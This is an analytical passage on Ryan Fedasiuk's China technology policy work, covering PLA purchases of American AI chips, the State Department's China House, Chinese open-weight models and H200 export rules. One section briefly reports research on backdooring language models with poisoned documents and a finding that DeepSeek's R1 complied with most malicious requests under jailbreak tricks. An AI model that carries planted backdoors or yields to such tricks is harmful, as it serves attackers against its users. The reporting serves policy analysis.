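Later research has supported the finding about American chips. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick reported hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026), Costello's analysis for the data company WireScreen, covered more than 3,800 procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reported that PLA units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and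 2025, and that nearly half of these requests were for the A100 or A800.

Fedasiuk and his coauthors recommended feature-based controls in 2022 because intermediaries made end-user controls so easy to avoid, but intermediaries have helped the PLA get around feature-based controls too. Still, the rules seem to have made buying harder, since WireScreen found failed tenders and shortages among suppliers. Universities remain a route around the rules. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) counts at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutions obtained between July 2025 and January 2026.

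Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, and that China doesn't need them to build its military. McFaul and Bresnick respond with examples of the PLA seeking Nvidia chips. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s for research that included electromagnetic and infrared modelling. In July 2024 a unit that wanted time on a supercomputer required the supplier to be able to provide V100s or A100s.

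Such requests suggest that the Chinese military doesn't avoid American chips, but they don't show that it depends on them. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* reports that the WireScreen records include suppliers' agreements to deliver but not the final deliveries. Costello nonetheless told the newspaper that the records showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military, but records of this kind can't prove that. After reviewing hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records, Reuters reported that the PLA and its affiliates were still using Nvidia chips and seeking more, in an article carried by the Taipei Times (2025). Reuters could not establish whether all the products in those documents existed.

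The PLA may also be relying less on American designs. Fedasiuk and his coauthors found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips in the 2020 records, whereas many of the recent notices require domestic technology. However, Sam Bresnick argued in Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (June 2026) that access to advanced American designs remains strategically important.

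The best reason to agree with Fedasiuk is that the PLA can benefit from American chips indirectly. Its units have asked for systems built on models from DeepSeek and other Chinese companies, including a cyber training platform and software to control groups of unmanned vehicles. DeepSeek and several of the others trained their models on American-designed chips. A PLA unit can use these models without buying any Nvidia hardware, so Huang could be right about the PLA's own computers and still underestimate how much it gains from American chips.

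## State Department service and work since 2024

Fedasiuk joined the State Department on CSET's fellowship in 2022, the year the United States adopted the kind of chip controls he had recommended. His biographies say only in general terms that he advised on technology policy and on relations between the US and Chinese governments. Besides his part in launching the Office of China Coordination, the only specific duty the Federalist Society's biography mentions is serving as the US government's "main point of contact" with the Chinese Embassy in Washington.

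CNAS's page doesn't mention the embassy role, but an adviser on bilateral affairs could well have had it, since someone has to arrange meetings and pass on routine messages. The role probably doesn't mean he handled the most serious exchanges, which normally fall to senior officials. The Federalist Society gives no dates for it, so he may not have held it in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States and relations got much worse.

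### China House and the balloon

In December 2022, the State Department reorganised its China desk into the Office of China Coordination, informally called China House. The reorganisation aimed to sharpen American policy in the regions where China's growing influence challenges the United States and its allies, according to Reuters' May 2023 investigation *Why the US delayed China sanctions after shooting down a spy balloon*. Rick Waters, the deputy assistant secretary for China and Taiwan, led the office.

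The balloon appeared two months later. Some officials expected it to speed up measures the administration had already planned against China, but the department held many of them back. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing. On 6 February Waters told staff by email that Blinken's guidance was to delay actions unrelated to the balloon, and that they could return to them in a few weeks. Two of Reuters' sources said Waters told a staff meeting in late March that the department would "move on" from the incident. AFP's *First US official visits China since Balloons; US firm under investigation* (2023) described his own visit to China that month as a low-key return to dialogue.

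One of the delayed measures was a set of rules the Commerce Department had written to revoke licences for sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, including sales of less sensitive technology. The defence and energy departments were ready to support the rules, but the committee responsible for the decision did not vote because the State Department objected. The department also put off sanctions on Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang. Some of them worked for the United Front Work Department, which Fedasiuk had written about at CSET.

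Reuters relied on internal emails and four anonymous sources, who all feared that the department was failing to push back against China. They thought it was repeating an older policy of engagement, in which China won concessions in return for high-level talks that produced little. They also blamed the delays for low morale at China House and vacancy rates as high as 40%. Senior officials admitted the morale problem but blamed the reorganisation, and one said the department had coordinated a record number of sanctions, export controls and similar actions. Daniel Kritenbrink, the department's top diplomat for East Asia, told senators that managing competition with China had to include senior-level communication.

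The email is solid evidence of the delay. The evidence for what caused the vacancies is weaker, since it comes from four critics of the policy, and a new office might have had many empty posts anyway during a reorganisation. The criticism also applies more to the department's leaders than to China House. The department first postponed the Xinjiang sanctions in October 2022, before the office opened. The sources said the resistance on Huawei came from Wendy Sherman, the deputy secretary of state, who wanted to reschedule Blinken's trip.

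Neither Reuters nor AFP mentions Fedasiuk. He helped set up the office, but no source connects him to the delays, the Huawei rules or either side of the dispute inside the department. His contact with the embassy is not evidence that he favoured the softer line.

### Return to public writing

The journalist Rishi Iyengar wrote *Why the Salt Typhoon Hack Is Freaking Everyone Out* (December 2024) for *Foreign Policy*, about a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. CNAS wrongly lists Fedasiuk as the article's author, but says in a separate entry only that the article features him.

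At AEI he has a joint appointment in the foreign and defence policy programme and the Center for Technology, Science, and Energy. He also writes *Choosing Victory*, a free newsletter on technology and US-China relations. The newsletter directory Reletter lists its posts on "strong AI", the limits of American restraint and how to protect oneself from AI, and the text of a speech he gave to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

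### The spread of Chinese models

At CSET, Fedasiuk had studied how American technology reached China. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026), published in April by the defence website War on the Rocks, is about technology moving the other way, in the form of open-weight models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it.

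Fedasiuk wrote that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. Such a share is hard to measure because people who run a downloaded model on their own computers don't have to report it. He saw four risks in this growth.

The first risk is that someone could hide a backdoor in a model, a flaw that stays inactive until the model receives a particular input. Fedasiuk cited research by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor in a mid-sized language model. A security company had also found about 352,000 suspicious files in models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. These findings are good evidence that the supply chain is insecure, but they don't show a Chinese company planting a backdoor. Fedasiuk acknowledged that the problem "is not about China, but about AI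 as a technology". He suggested security rules for sites that host models, a certificate for models that pass an integrity test, and a law on who is liable when a poisoned model causes harm.

His second concern was that Beijing could obtain whatever users send to a Chinese company's servers, because China's National Intelligence Law requires companies to help the state's intelligence work. A start-up that uses DeepSeek's online service to help write software, for example, sends parts of its code to China. Fedasiuk expected the risks of Chinese models to "eclipse those of TikTok", but he wrote that most users of these models run them on their own computers. Those users needn't send anything to China, so the comparison with TikTok is convincing only for the online services. His proposed remedies are narrower than the comparison suggests. He would require companies to disclose where they process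 users' data and bar federal contractors from using models that process data in countries Washington has designated as adversaries.

Third, Chinese models refuse dangerous requests less often. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for comparable American models. The gap is too large to dismiss, but R1 was more than a year old when Fedasiuk wrote. He also cited a 72% rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since 2024, without showing how many involved Chinese models. More direct evidence came from Google, which discovered malware that uses Alibaba's Qwen models to generate new code during an attack.

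Fedasiuk wanted the Commerce Department to require any model on an American cloud service to pass minimum safety tests, which he expected to exclude many Chinese models. Criminals could still download those models elsewhere, but he replied that they can also buy software exploits on the dark web, and that this is no reason for Google or Amazon to host them. This is a fair argument about what American companies should distribute, but the rule would mostly affect law-abiding customers, who are the most likely to use an American cloud service.

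The fourth risk was economic. American companies spent over $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and cheap Chinese models that run on small computers could reduce the return on that investment. Fedasiuk pointed out that Singapore's national AI programme had chosen Qwen as its foundation. He did not think restrictions would help in countries where price matters most, and he wanted the United States to offer a good open-weight or low-cost model of its own.

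He opposed a general ban on Chinese models for much the same reason he had doubted end-user controls on chips in 2022. Intermediaries can pass on access to a model just as they can resell a chip, so he preferred rules based on what a model does to rules based on who made it. Such rules are harder to apply to models than to chips, though, because anyone can copy a model's weights, while only a few factories make advanced chips.

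Cai Cuihong, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, argues that more American pressure on Chinese models would backfire. She says Chinese developers are now trying to catch up with closed American models, and that pressure would turn this into a different contest that Washington fears more. Her warning applies most clearly to an outright ban, which Fedasiuk also rejects. But a safety test that he expects to exclude many Chinese models is also pressure, and Beijing might not see much difference between the test and a ban.

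### Whether China will close its best models

In October 2026 AEI published Fedasiuk's *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, which predicts that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Others had already speculated about this since DeepSeek released a capable reasoning model in January 2025, according to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In July 2026, as Chinese models such as Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closed the gap with the leading systems, Shen's *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* reported that policy analysts thought a change in regulation might be imminent.

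Beijing has an obvious security reason to close its best models. Anyone can use a downloaded model for cyberattacks, the developer can't take it back, and the danger grows as the models improve.

Webster nonetheless thinks that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some people took as a decision to keep releasing models, but he also called for AI to be secure and controllable. An important Chinese regulation on generative AI likewise requires equal emphasis on development and security, so both sides of the argument can cite official policy.

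Three weeks after Fedasiuk's article, Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) discussed a surprise Chinese proposal for new export controls. She argued that Beijing was making clear it could cut off its open models, but was not doing so for now. She thought the stakes were enormous for China's AI industry and even higher for the foreign start-ups and research institutions that use its models.

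The proposal makes Fedasiuk's prediction more plausible, although Thorbecke is right that having the power to restrict models doesn't mean China will use it. Both could turn out to be right if China keeps its strongest models at home and goes on releasing weaker ones, which would protect most of its foreign users from a sudden loss.

If Chinese developers closed their models, the risks that Fedasiuk described in April would also change. People normally use a closed model through its developer's servers, so foreign customers who stayed with the best Chinese models would send more data to China. Criminals would find it harder to get the newest models but would keep the old ones. American companies might win back some customers.

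### Talking to Beijing about AI

The April article proposes only American measures, not negotiations with Beijing over Chinese companies' weak safeguards. Fedasiuk discussed relations between the two governments in several appearances in September 2026. He spoke about Chinese AI governance at the Sydney Dialogue on 14 September. On 24 September he gave interviews about the summit between Trump and Xi and, on the BBC, about possible areas of AI cooperation. AEI published his article *AI Is Learning to Think Between the Words* on 2 September.

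Weak safeguards are a plausible subject for such talks, since Xi has also called for AI to be controllable. Sceptics could repeat the complaint Reuters' sources made in 2023, that Washington gives up too much for meetings that achieve little. That is a good reason not to trade away export controls for a dialogue, but a weaker objection to talks that require no concessions, such as an exchange of information about how criminals misuse models.

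### Selling chips to China

In April 2026 Fedasiuk also wrote favourably of the Trump administration's plan to export complete packages of American AI to partner countries. He did not discuss selling chips to China, although the administration had reopened that question with its decision on Nvidia's H200. The January 2026 rule implementing that decision lets officials consider licences case by case for chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. It could permit exports of up to one million chips, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

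The rule keeps the kind of technical ceiling that Fedasiuk and his coauthors favoured in 2022. But a case-by-case review presumably also requires officials to judge which Chinese buyers they can trust, and he had argued that intermediaries make such judgements unreliable. His 2022 view helps less in deciding how high the ceiling should be, since he wanted neither open sales to the PLA nor a full embargo.

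The right level depends partly on what China can produce. In August 2026, Fedasiuk wrote about Huawei, China's largest chip designer, in *Huawei Can't Shrink Its Chips, So It's Folding Them*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the H200 was about 30% more powerful than Huawei's best chip, and that Huawei did not expect to match it until late 2027. Carnegie also cited estimates that American companies would make at least fifty times as many chips as Chinese ones in 2026, after adjusting for performance. On these figures, a large number of H200s would give China computing power it could not yet produce itself.

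ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, makes the opposite case in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). Like Steinfeld, ITIF thinks restrictions help China's own chip industry. It notes that in September 2025 Beijing banned Chinese firms from buying Nvidia products, a month after Washington allowed sales of the weaker H20, and concludes that the American restrictions had been giving Beijing what it wanted.

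The same events also support Fedasiuk's doubt in 2022 that controls would add much to China's push for its own chips. Beijing kept favouring domestic suppliers after Washington relaxed the controls, so selling more chips might not make China give up that effort. Chinese commentators disagree about buying the H200 too, according to *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory. Opponents fear that China would become dependent again and that Washington could cut off the supply. Supporters argue that without the most advanced chips Chinese AI would be at a serious disadvantage to American AI, which is also the main American argument for refusing to sell them.
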